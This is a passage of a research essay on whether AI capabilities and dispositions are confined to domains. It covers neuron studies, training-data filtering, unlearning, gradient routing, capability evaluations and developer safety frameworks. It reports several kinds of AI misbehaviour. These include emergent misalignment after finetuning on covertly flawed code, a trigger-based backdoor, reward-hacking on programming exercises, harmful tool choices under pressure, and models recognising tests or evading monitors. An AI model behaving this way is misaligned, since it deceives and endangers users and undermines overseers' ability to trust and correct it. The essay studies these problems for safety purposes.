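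But minimal pairs could hide a general ability. A neuron that has the same activation on both versions of a question scores zero, however important it is to the answer. Suppose a model has a general procedure for keeping track of a question while comparing the possible answers. The procedure would run in the same way whether Ali won or lost the competition, and whether the duck was made of rubber or iron. Attribution patching would therefore give its neurons low scores in every domain and leave them out of the comparison. The method is best at finding neurons that represent the difference between the two versions, and that difference varies by domain.

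The specialised neurons are modules only in the loose sense, because these results don't show that they are encapsulated. They all read from and write to the same residual stream. Suppose the drawer in the story about Anna's keys is made of clear glass. After Ben moves the keys, Anna will see that the drawer is empty and look somewhere else. An encapsulated social module could not use the fact that the drawer is glass, so it would still predict that Anna will look there, much as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them.

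To test for encapsulation, a researcher could change only the drawer's material and check whether the neurons that represent Anna's belief respond. The ablation experiments did not do this, and most of their questions can be answered within one domain. The small losses across domains show that physical neurons are not very important for simple social questions, but they might be essential for a question about a glass drawer.

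### Social reasoning, strategy and deception

The tasks in these experiments are short, and most require an answer of only a word or two. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* notes that most detailed circuit studies use small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because models were generally poor at it. None of the circuit studies described so far tests whether a model can outwit an opponent, carry out a long plan or deceive someone.

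In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether theory of mind relies on the same mechanisms as pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, scores on the two correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than scores on grammar and sentence meaning did. The 0.68 correlation is no stronger than the one Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories, so a general factor might explain it.

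Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore also looked inside the models. They compared activity on stories that require theory of mind with activity on similar stories that don't, including stories based on economic games, and then tested the role of the units whose activity differed. They report "suggestive evidence" that the two skills share mechanisms. An earlier study with fewer stories had found no strong evidence for units specialised in theory of mind. Hanna and colleagues criticise this way of choosing units because it tends to select a few neurons with unusually large activations, and disabling those can damage almost any skill.

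*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) is the closest study of strategy. The researchers had four models play 144 two-player games with two actions per player, covering every way of ranking the outcomes. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activity could identify which action the model's own payoffs favoured, with accuracy scores of 0.77 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. They could not identify which action the opponent's payoffs favoured.

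Ferraz and colleagues also strengthened the signal for the model's own payoffs to see whether its preference would change. They tested nine games in which each player has one action that is best whatever the other does, and in two versions of Qwen2.5 the preference moved in the expected direction in all nine. They found no reliable effect in games where the best action depends on what the opponent does, and the results in a Llama model were mixed.

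The signal therefore had its clearest effect in the games that require the least strategy. A player can choose well in those nine games by comparing numbers, without thinking about the other player. The apparently strategic mechanism may be technical, and the study did not test whether the same activity matters for arithmetic or reasoning about beliefs.

The two versions of Qwen2.5 also show that behaviour can reveal little about mechanisms. One was only pre-trained, and the other was also trained to follow instructions. They made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases, and the payoff signal was about equally clear in both. But only the instruction-trained version's signal helped to predict choices beyond what the payoffs themselves predicted.

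A model may also have useful information about its opponent and fail to act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in games with hidden information, such as a private card, models' internal beliefs about what they could not see were sometimes more accurate than their stated ones. Ferraz and colleagues report that these internal beliefs influenced the models' moves only weakly and inconsistently. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports a closer connection in repeated games of cooperation and betrayal, where models' internal beliefs seemed to inform their behaviour. Strategic competence may therefore depend as much on the links between parts of a network as on the parts, and counting shared neurons does not measure those links.

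Deception probably depends on links between several abilities. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a model that deceives strategically needs to understand its own situation, choose actions for their consequences, and represent what others believe. If these abilities use different neurons, a model could have all three before it could combine them, and a search for a single set of deception neurons might find nothing. To test whether deception depends on these links, researchers could disable the neurons a model uses to track beliefs and check whether it can still bluff.

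## Whether a capability or a fault can be confined to one domain

If two skills are separable, a developer should be able to build a model that has one and lacks the other. Researchers have tried this with biology, medicine and several other subjects. A model may also pick up a bad habit from one narrow kind of training, and developers need to know whether that habit affects its behavior in other domains.

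### Scientists who know nothing about people

The most ambitious proposal would separate technical competence from social competence. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* calls for research on advanced systems without "human models", meaning learned models of what people prefer, approve of, or do.

People who favor limiting an AI's knowledge to one domain argue mainly that its ignorance of other domains makes it easier to check. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport network, and inspectors examine the plan before anyone builds it. A system that understands people may produce a plan that suits the inspectors better than the passengers. A system that understands only transport is much less able to do that, so its approved plans are more trustworthy.

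Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all plans are good and inspectors approve every good one. If they also approve 10% of the bad plans, 91% of approved plans are good (0.50 out of 0.55). If the system's knowledge of inspectors raises the approval rate for bad plans to 80%, only 56% of approved plans are good (0.50 out of 0.90).

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. They think a small error could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them, so the worst errors would be less likely in a system that knew little about people.

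The STEM AI proposal applies this idea to research. Developers would train a powerful model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. Unlike Drexler's bounded services, which would each be limited to a particular task, STEM AI would be a single, very capable system with limited knowledge.

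Narrow scientific AI systems already exist, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needs no knowledge of psychology. A general AI scientist would be much harder to build without that knowledge, because current models learn to reason largely from text that people wrote, and most of that text reveals something about its authors. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that training in a computer-generated world would teach a system less about people. But such a system would have to discover good methods of reasoning without human examples to copy.

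The main objection is that a strong reasoner may infer things it was never taught. A transport problem contains clues about the size of human bodies and the hours people work. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it. A system with goals in the outside world would also have a reason to study people, and if it learned quickly, it would not stay ignorant of them for long. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that a superhuman engineer would need only a little more training to become good at psychology.

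Inference needs evidence, however, and nobody could work out from algebra alone that people tell small lies to spare each other's feelings. General patterns are easier to infer than particular facts. Game theory is a branch of mathematics, so a system trained on mathematics could learn a good deal about bluffing without any information about people. STEM AI might therefore have little social competence but considerable strategic competence.

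### Leaving a subject out of the training text

Experiments on withholding knowledge have used much smaller domains than "people". In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist keywords. The stricter filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of those used in the main stage of training. In the other version, a small language model reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. All the models trained on the same amount of text.

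The loss was hard to measure with the usual test, WMDP-Bio, which uses multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%, so a model that knew no biology but had learned this trick would score almost as well.

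O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but showed no overall loss on tests of reading comprehension, everyday physical reasoning, and general knowledge outside biology.

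Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, with medicine as the unwanted subject. If a news report about a war contains two sentences about a disease outbreak, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole report, but a token filter can hide the medical words and keep the rest.

Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Correct answers to ordinary health questions became at least ten times rarer, and one answer included the statement "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Scores fell slightly in biology, but not noticeably in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

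Rathi and Radford also expressed the loss as a slowdown, which is how many times as much training compute a filtered model needs to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering.

These figures sound more extreme than they are, because prediction error falls slowly as computing increases. If error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing and the exponent is invented for illustration, a 30-fold slowdown raises the error by 19% and a 7,000-fold slowdown raises it by 56%.

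The slowdown grew with the size of the model. If larger models had been inferring medicine from the biology and chemistry still in their training data, the slowdown should have shrunk. This is some evidence against the objection that models will infer whatever developers withhold. But models with 1.8 billion parameters reason poorly, and a much stronger model might infer more from the same data.

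### Removing a subject after training

Filtering requires a developer to train a new model. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished one. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced a well-known method, RMU (short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), together with the WMDP questions in 2024. As Rathi and Radford explain, it trains the model further so that its internal activity becomes random on unwanted text and stays the same on other text. In symbols, the training minimises

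‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

Here x_f is unwanted text and x_r is other text. The model's activity at a chosen layer is h₀ before the change and h after it. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far the activity moves in that direction, and α sets the balance between the two aims.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues lowered the score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, while the score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by about one point. The difference suggests that biology knowledge can be separated from general knowledge, though a model that fails to use its knowledge can get the same scores as a model that has none. Suppressed knowledge can sometimes return, so a low score after unlearning is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than a low score from a model that was never trained on the text.

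### Giving a subject its own parts

The ablation studies looked for neurons that a trained model happened to use for a domain. With gradient routing, developers choose the neurons before training and direct the training updates from that domain's data to them.

Let θ_F be the connections reserved for the unwanted subject and θ_R all the others. In one version of the method, when the model trains on the unwanted subject, only the reserved connections change:

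θ_F → θ_F − η∇L, while θ_R stays as it is.

When the model trains on text from other subjects, the developers switch off the reserved connections (θ_F), so only the rest (θ_R) change. After training, they delete θ_F, which leaves a model that has learned nothing directly from text they labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a test in which researchers routed just 20 tokens related to virology into 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters, then later removed those neurons. Even after an attempt to restore the knowledge, the model's loss (its prediction error) was 0.182 higher on biology text from the WMDP project and 0.032 higher on general text, which means it gave the right next token roughly 17% and 3% less probability, respectively. The difference remained when the researchers left the 20 tokens out of the calculation,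 so related knowledge must have collected in the same neurons.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared this with two filters. One dropped the biology articles, and the other also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

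At any given level of general performance, routing removed more biology than either filter. The routed model's final error on the neighbouring subjects was between those of the two filtered models, so it seems to have kept some medicine and chemistry while learning less biology from them. Routing reduced the model's general knowledge by as much as training with 5–6% less computing would have.

Routing also works well when some of the text is unlabelled. In a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Training on the unlabelled Spanish had mostly changed the reserved parts, apparently because those parts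 already handled Spanish.

This fits the separate-capabilities view, since related knowledge collected in one place even though it was not forced there every time. But English and Spanish stories share few words, and two domains described in the same vocabulary may be harder to separate.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave one model four removable modules, for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could offer the virology module to a vaccine laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those of filtering. Switching on several modules at once did no harm.

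The simplest experiment shows most clearly what a model still knows after a topic is removed. It used small models trained on children's stories, with four of the 48 topics treated as removable. A model's score on each topic is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict that topic's stories equally well. A score of 1 means the model is as good as the ordinary one, and 0 means it has learned nothing useful.

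A model trained without any stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on such stories. A model with a removable module scored 0.61 on them after the researchers switched the module off. A model can therefore learn, from stories about other things, most of what it needs to predict a story about a deadline.

For medicine, a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a score of about 0.0001. The two studies used different models and somewhat different calculations, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. How cleanly a domain can be removed seems to depend on how much of it the model can also learn from other text.

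The modules are also less independent than their name suggests. Whenever a module is active, the rest of the network is active too, so the module only adds to what the shared parts already do. Roland and colleagues could vary how often text from a special subject changed the shared parts. Letting it do so more often made the model better at the subject but made the module harder to separate. A virology module is therefore domain specific but not encapsulated, since it cannot work without the shared parts, although they can work without it.

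### Facts about pathogens and skill in planning

All these successes involve subjects with their own vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that scientific knowledge is easy to filter because it is precise and comes from a small share of documents. If they are right, a skill such as planning would probably be much harder to remove.

A fact about one pathogen appears in few places, and someone who has never read it usually can't derive it from facts about other pathogens. Plans, by contrast, appear in recipes, travel guides, military histories, proofs and crime novels, and practice with one kind probably helps with others. No list of keywords would find all this text, and removing it would leave little to train on. Even then, the model might learn to plan from something else. In one of the training experiments, a Qwen model's planning score rose by about 12 points after practice on mathematics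 alone.

Deleting the parts that a model uses for planning would also damage skills that the developer wants to keep, because a model that can't put steps in order can't write a long program or run an experiment. Deleting the name of a gene would not damage those skills.

Planning is hard to remove because so many other activities teach it and use it, not simply because it is a skill rather than a fact. Spanish is also a skill, and removing it from the bilingual model worked well. Writing Lisp is a skill too, but a programmer who knows other languages already has most of it, so a Lisp module needs to hold only the part specific to Lisp.

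Most kinds of social competence, like planning, can be learned from many kinds of text. A developer could filter out textbooks on negotiation, but novels, emails and court records would still show how people bargain and deceive. Filtering web text is therefore unlikely to produce a system that lacks knowledge of people, and STEM AI would need a different source of training data.

None of these experiments tried to remove planning, persuasion or deception. The biology tests also measure what a model knows, not whether it could carry out a project. A model without the relevant facts may still be good at finding them, organising them and solving practical problems, so filtering can remove the knowledge a dangerous capability requires and leave these other skills intact.

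### A fault that spread from code to conversation

Very narrow training can change a model's dispositions in other domains. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or the future of AI.

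The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful to people, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the change spread well beyond programming but did not show in most answers.

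The model trained on flawed code became hostile in other domains when its examples implied an intention to deceive. A model trained on secure code did not, and neither did a model trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user said it was for a class on computer security. Since both flawed-code models had practised the same technical task, the hostility apparently came from learning to be the kind of character that would secretly supply flawed code, rather than from learning to write it.

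Later work on the network's internal features supports this reading. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI compared models before and after such training. One feature, normally active on text about morally dubious characters, had become more active after the training. Strengthening it made an ordinary model give bad answers, and weakening it made the misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred good examples also largely restored good behaviour.

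A feature of this kind would explain why a model's behaviour can change in many domains at once. Web text teaches a model to imitate honest experts, swindlers and fictional villains. Training on code with hidden flaws could make the model imitate swindlers more often across domains, which is a small change because it can already do so. Similarly, in the mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning seemed mostly to change how often a model used strategies it already had. Teaching a model virology is different because it has to learn thousands of separate facts.

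Evidence from filtering training data also hints that dispositions are harder to localise. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their own success with two earlier studies that removed toxic and other harmful text. The resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text, possibly because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Rudeness also requires no specialist knowledge, so a model can learn or infer it from almost any text.

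Yet developers can sometimes confine a fault deliberately. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) directed a model's habit of cheating on programming exercises into removable parts of the model. Removing those parts cut the cheating rate from as much as 38% to nearly zero.

A fault can spread across subjects but still be confined to prompts that contain a particular cue. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the training examples included flawed code only when the prompt contained a specific trigger. The trained model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present and behaved normally when it was absent.

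### Unsafe choices in four domains

When training changes how a model behaves in one domain, the change may spread to others, but models' ordinary behaviour also varies between domains. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when a harmful shortcut is available. Its 979 scenarios cover cyber security, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI copying or deploying itself without permission).

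In each scenario, the model has a task and two simulated tools, either of which is supposed to complete it. The instructions warn against one tool and describe the harm it would do. The permitted tool keeps returning errors, while messages put the model under pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money. With six kinds of pressure, there are 5,874 tests in all. Because the tools do the difficult work, a model can choose the harmful one even if it has no dangerous skill of its own.

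All the models made more unsafe choices under pressure, and the score for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%. Giving the harmful tools innocent names also raised the score for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warnings and the tools' effects stayed the same.

The rate of unsafe choices differed between the four domains, and the pattern changed when the tools had harmless-sounding names. Some of the difference between domains such as chemistry and cyber security may therefore come from how alarming the tool names sounded. A model that reacts mainly to alarming words has the same disposition in every domain, even if its scores differ.

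Different scores in two domains also don't show that conduct in one is independent of conduct in the other. As with benchmarks, every model could do better in chemistry than in cyber security, and the two sets of scores could still correlate strongly across models.

Sehwag and colleagues also found that safety was almost unrelated to general capability. The correlation was only about 0.10, so capability explains about 1% of the variation in safety, and a tester can infer almost nothing from it about how a model will behave under pressure. This is good evidence that capability and disposition need separate tests. It does not settle whether dispositions are general, because a trait can be unrelated to skill and still affect everything a model does. A person's honesty, for example, could be consistent at home and at work without having any connection to their mathematical talent.

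### Comparing the spread of conduct and skill

Dividing the change in an untrained domain by the change in the trained one gives a rough way to compare how far a fault and a capability spread. After training on flawed code, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests and gave bad answers to about 20% of the selected questions, a ratio of at most about 0.25. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on puzzles about liars, its score rose by 77 points on those puzzles and by 24 in mathematics, a ratio of about 0.31.

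By this measure, conduct did not spread more than skill. But the comparison favours skill in two ways. Logic puzzles are much closer to mathematics than programming is to questions about the future of humanity, and much of the gain in mathematics was probably elicitation, whereas the hostile answers were a new pattern of behaviour. The choice of questions has the opposite effect, because the fault showed clearly on the eight that were used. With the broader set, the ratio for conduct falls below 0.1.

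Changes to a model's conduct seem to spread across domains more readily than changes to its factual knowledge. Training on a few thousand examples about code changed how a model talked about people. Models trained without medical data knew slightly less biology but showed no measurable loss in other nonmedical subjects. It is unclear how changes to general skills such as planning and persuasion compare, because no experiment has changed both one of these skills and a disposition in the same model, then measured the effects on tasks that differ equally from the training.

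Betley and colleagues' two sets of flawed code would be a good starting point for such an experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model on each set, then test both copies on negotiation, long-range planning and honesty under pressure. If conduct spreads across domains but skill does not, the two copies should differ in honesty but negotiate and plan as well as each other and the original model. The researchers would need to grade skill separately from willingness to help, since a model that has become hostile may fail a task on purpose.

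## What a test in one domain can certify

If a new model fails every task in a hacking test, its developer might conclude that the model can't hack, that it is probably weak in other domains too, or that it is safe to release.

Failing a hacking test is much stronger evidence that a model can't hack than that it is bad at persuasion or safe overall. Even the first conclusion is justified only if the testers gave the model every chance to succeed. To infer that the model is also bad at persuasion, the developer needs evidence that the two skills rise and fall together. To call the model safe, the developer also needs to know what the model tends to do, who will have access to it, and which safeguards will limit it.

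### Whether the model lacks the skill

A model can fail many times in a row and still have a success rate high enough to matter. A model with success rate p fails n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so at the usual 5% significance level, n failures rule out only success rates above roughly 3/n. After 100 failures, a success rate of 3% is still plausible, and at that rate an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

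Attackers can afford many attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using a new Anthropic model to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total, and the most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. If one run in a thousand finds such a flaw, a tester who pays for 50 runs has only about a 5% chance of finding one.

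Results also depend on the software around the model. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how well models wrote exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' programs. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 on 21 of the flaws. No other model did so in the benchmark's standard set-up, but one did on two flaws with the help of proprietary software.

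Testers also need the right version of the model. A model that refuses to help with an attack can get the same score as one that can't help, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes some results from a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Models also change during development. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better.

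OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts and tools may bring out more. A clean result is therefore good evidence about the version tested, with the tools and number of attempts used. The evidence weakens as any of these change.

### From a tested domain to an untested one

Suppose testers have measured a model's hacking skill accurately but have not tested its persuasion. Let x be its hacking score and y its unknown persuasion score, both in standard deviations from the average model. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then y has an expected value of rx and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The chance that the model is above a danger line d in persuasion is

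1 − Φ((d − rx) / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

This example sets the danger line at 1.5 standard deviations above the average persuasion score, and the correlation between hacking and persuasion at 0.68, the median that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories. Among models with the same hacking score, persuasion scores then have a smaller standard deviation of √(1 − 0.68²), or 0.73. For a model with an average hacking score, the danger line is 1.5/0.73 = 2.05 of these smaller deviations above the expected persuasion score, and the chance of crossing it is about 2%. For a model one standard deviation above average in hacking, the line is only 1.12 of the smaller deviations above the expected score, and the chance is about 13%. If the domains are unrelated, the chance is 6.7% whatever the model's hacking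 score.

The table gives the chance for other scores and correlations:

| Hacking score | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.68 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0 | 6.7% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 22.2% | 42.4% | 75.4% |

When abilities in two domains are correlated, the higher a model scores in one, the more likely it is to be dangerous in the other. With a correlation of 0.68, a model that scores more than about 0.6 standard deviations above average in hacking is more likely to be dangerous at persuasion than a model the testers know nothing about. This is true even if the model passes the hacking test by scoring below the danger line.

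Reporting only that the model passed discards most of this information. Suppose the danger line is 1.5 in both domains. Knowing that a model is below the line in hacking only lowers the chance that it is above the line in persuasion from 6.7% to about 4.3%. About 60% of the models that are dangerous at persuasion would still pass the hacking test. Developers who want others to judge a model's risk in untested domains should therefore publish scores as well as pass-or-fail results.

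### Why the calculation may fail for a new model

The correlation of 0.68 is not corrected for release date and comes from benchmarks that hardly test social skill, so the correlation between hacking and persuasion could be much lower. If it were 0.4, an average hacking score would barely reduce the risk that a model is highly persuasive.

A new frontier model also differs systematically from past models, because its developer has usually given it more computing power and better training. If a new generation is on average one standard deviation better at persuasion than the old one, 31% of its models are above the danger line instead of 6.7%. A tester who still used the old average would greatly underestimate the risk.

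If scores in different domains have risen together because developers invested in all of them, testers can't reliably infer one score from another once a developer's priorities change. A company that spends a year training a model to sell things could produce a very persuasive model with an ordinary hacking score.

The normal distribution is also an assumption. It matters little if the danger line is at 1.5 standard deviations, but a great deal if the line is further out. With the line at 3 standard deviations, a model with average hacking ability has about a 1 in 47,000 chance of being above it under the normal distribution. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, where extreme departures from the expected score are more common, the chance is about 1 in 350. There are too few frontier models to tell which distribution is right.

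Nobody knows where the danger line for persuasion is. Moving it from 1.5 to 1 gives a model with average hacking ability a nearly 9% chance of crossing it, up from 2%. The calculation helps show which assumptions matter, but developers should not use the 2% figure to certify a model.

### Whether the model is safe

Even accurate scores in every domain would not show that a model is safe, because they do not measure how it tends to behave. Training on flawed code made one model hostile in conversation, and in PropensityBench general capability was almost unrelated to safe choices under pressure. A tester therefore has to directly study what the model does when it could cause harm.

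A better-behaved model can also pose a greater risk. In its system card, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model "by essentially all available measures", but rates the risk from misaligned behaviour as higher than for earlier models, though still very low. The model rarely misbehaved, but it was skilled enough to do more damage when it did. If a hypothetical new model took a harmful action one fifth as often as its predecessor but did 20 times as much damage each time, the expected harm would be four times as large.

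Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows that a safety argument needs much more than skill tests. Its case on misaligned behaviour has eight main claims. One, which skill tests can help support, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern known and unknown misalignment, the precautions that would limit the harm, and whether Anthropic has considered the right threats.

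Each of those claims can be false even if the skill tests contain no errors. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Anthropic also warns that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, so evidence about an older model may not apply to a larger one.

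A model with dangerous skills, such as hacking, may still be safe to release if the developer limits who can use it and monitors what they do. Showing that the release is safe would then require evidence that these safeguards work, which a hacking test cannot provide.

### Which domains developers test

Developers' frameworks list the risks that lead to special testing or precautions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the fourth covers AI that can automate research.

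OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers four kinds of risk.

| | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
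|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Hacking | No threshold | Tracked | Three tiers |
| AI research | One threshold | Tracked as self-improvement | Part of loss of control |
| Persuasion | No threshold | Not tracked | Listed, without tiers |
| Deception | Part of the misalignment threshold | Research topic | Part of loss of control |
| Strategy | Part of the misalignment threshold | Not tracked | Part of hacking and loss of control |

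Persuasion has the weakest place on these lists. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023 but dropped it in 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion probably fits these criteria badly, because its effects are hard to measure and usually build up slowly.

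In the newer framework, OpenAI lists harmful manipulation but calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may deal with influence campaigns better than tests before release. Laboratory tests are poor at showing how real people respond. Monitoring can show this, but it detects a dangerous skill only after the public has access to the model.

In September 2025, the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The framework also covered weapons, hacking and AI research, and included an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

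OpenAI lists deception mainly as a way for models to escape control. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the Preparedness Framework's research topics include whether a model can conceal its capabilities or evade safeguards. In the newer framework, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it matches an expert on complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors can read its reasoning. OpenAI considers most of these tiers exploratory too.

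These frameworks treat strategic competence as part of other thresholds, not as a domain of its own. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's top hacking tier by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack when given a single high-level goal. A model could therefore become much better at bargaining or bluffing without crossing any threshold.

Developers' frameworks list what they have promised to test, but developers also test in other domains. Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold, yet the company tested Mythos Preview extensively for hacking and gave it to outside groups that tested it for hacking, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Anthropic then decided against a general release. According to the model's system card, the policy's requirements were not the reason.

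### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws is the clearest recent example of a dangerous skill that appeared quickly. Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, could find flaws but rarely exploit them. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. A developer who had relied on the older model's result to judge the new one would have badly underestimated it.

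Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. If this is right, the model resembles the driver in Yudkowsky's comparison, who can handle blue cars and therefore red ones.

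Anthropic may instead have trained the model directly on cyberattacks. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because there is plenty of software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack worked. A developer with training environments for programming could adapt them to hacking fairly easily. Carlini and colleagues describe the model as strong "across the board" but "strikingly capable" at security, and direct training would explain that unevenness.

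Epoch AI measured the size of the jump by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The index mostly measures the ability to write exploits. The evidence on the ability to find flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted 142% more serious flaws across 21 organisations in April 2026 than in the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, so some of the increase may be due to extra searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the heavily checked code of curl, a data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms.

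We can't tell from the seven-month lead where the skill came from, because both explanations predict a lead. The index measures how well models perform, not what their developers trained them to do. It would be more useful to compare the lead with the same model's progress in other domains. If its general capability were also seven months ahead of trend, the hacking result would need no special explanation, but if general capability were on trend, something specific to hacking would have to account for the lead.

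The evidence on general capability slightly favours Anthropic's account. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model's gains over its predecessors exceeded the earlier trend. But a general improvement and direct training could both have contributed.

Even a sudden improvement in hacking alone would not prove that Anthropic trained for it. Suppose an exploit requires ten steps. A model that completes each step 60% of the time would complete the exploit about 0.6% of the time, while one that completes each step 90% of the time would complete it about 35% of the time. A steady improvement in general reasoning could therefore look like a sudden new skill on any task with many steps.

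Anthropic's statement deserves more weight than an outside guess because the company has the training records. But the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out related training. For example, Anthropic could have trained the model to find and repair bugs, including security bugs, without ever rewarding an attack. To separate the effects, researchers could train two copies of the same base model, one on security tasks and the other on an equal amount of other programming.

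If Anthropic's account is correct, it is good evidence that technical skills can spread to neighbouring technical skills, but no evidence that they spread to social ones. Programming and hacking use the same languages and often the same tools, whereas persuading an official requires knowledge of people. Progress in programming is therefore a strong reason to test hacking again and a weaker reason to test persuasion.

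### Moderate skills that combine

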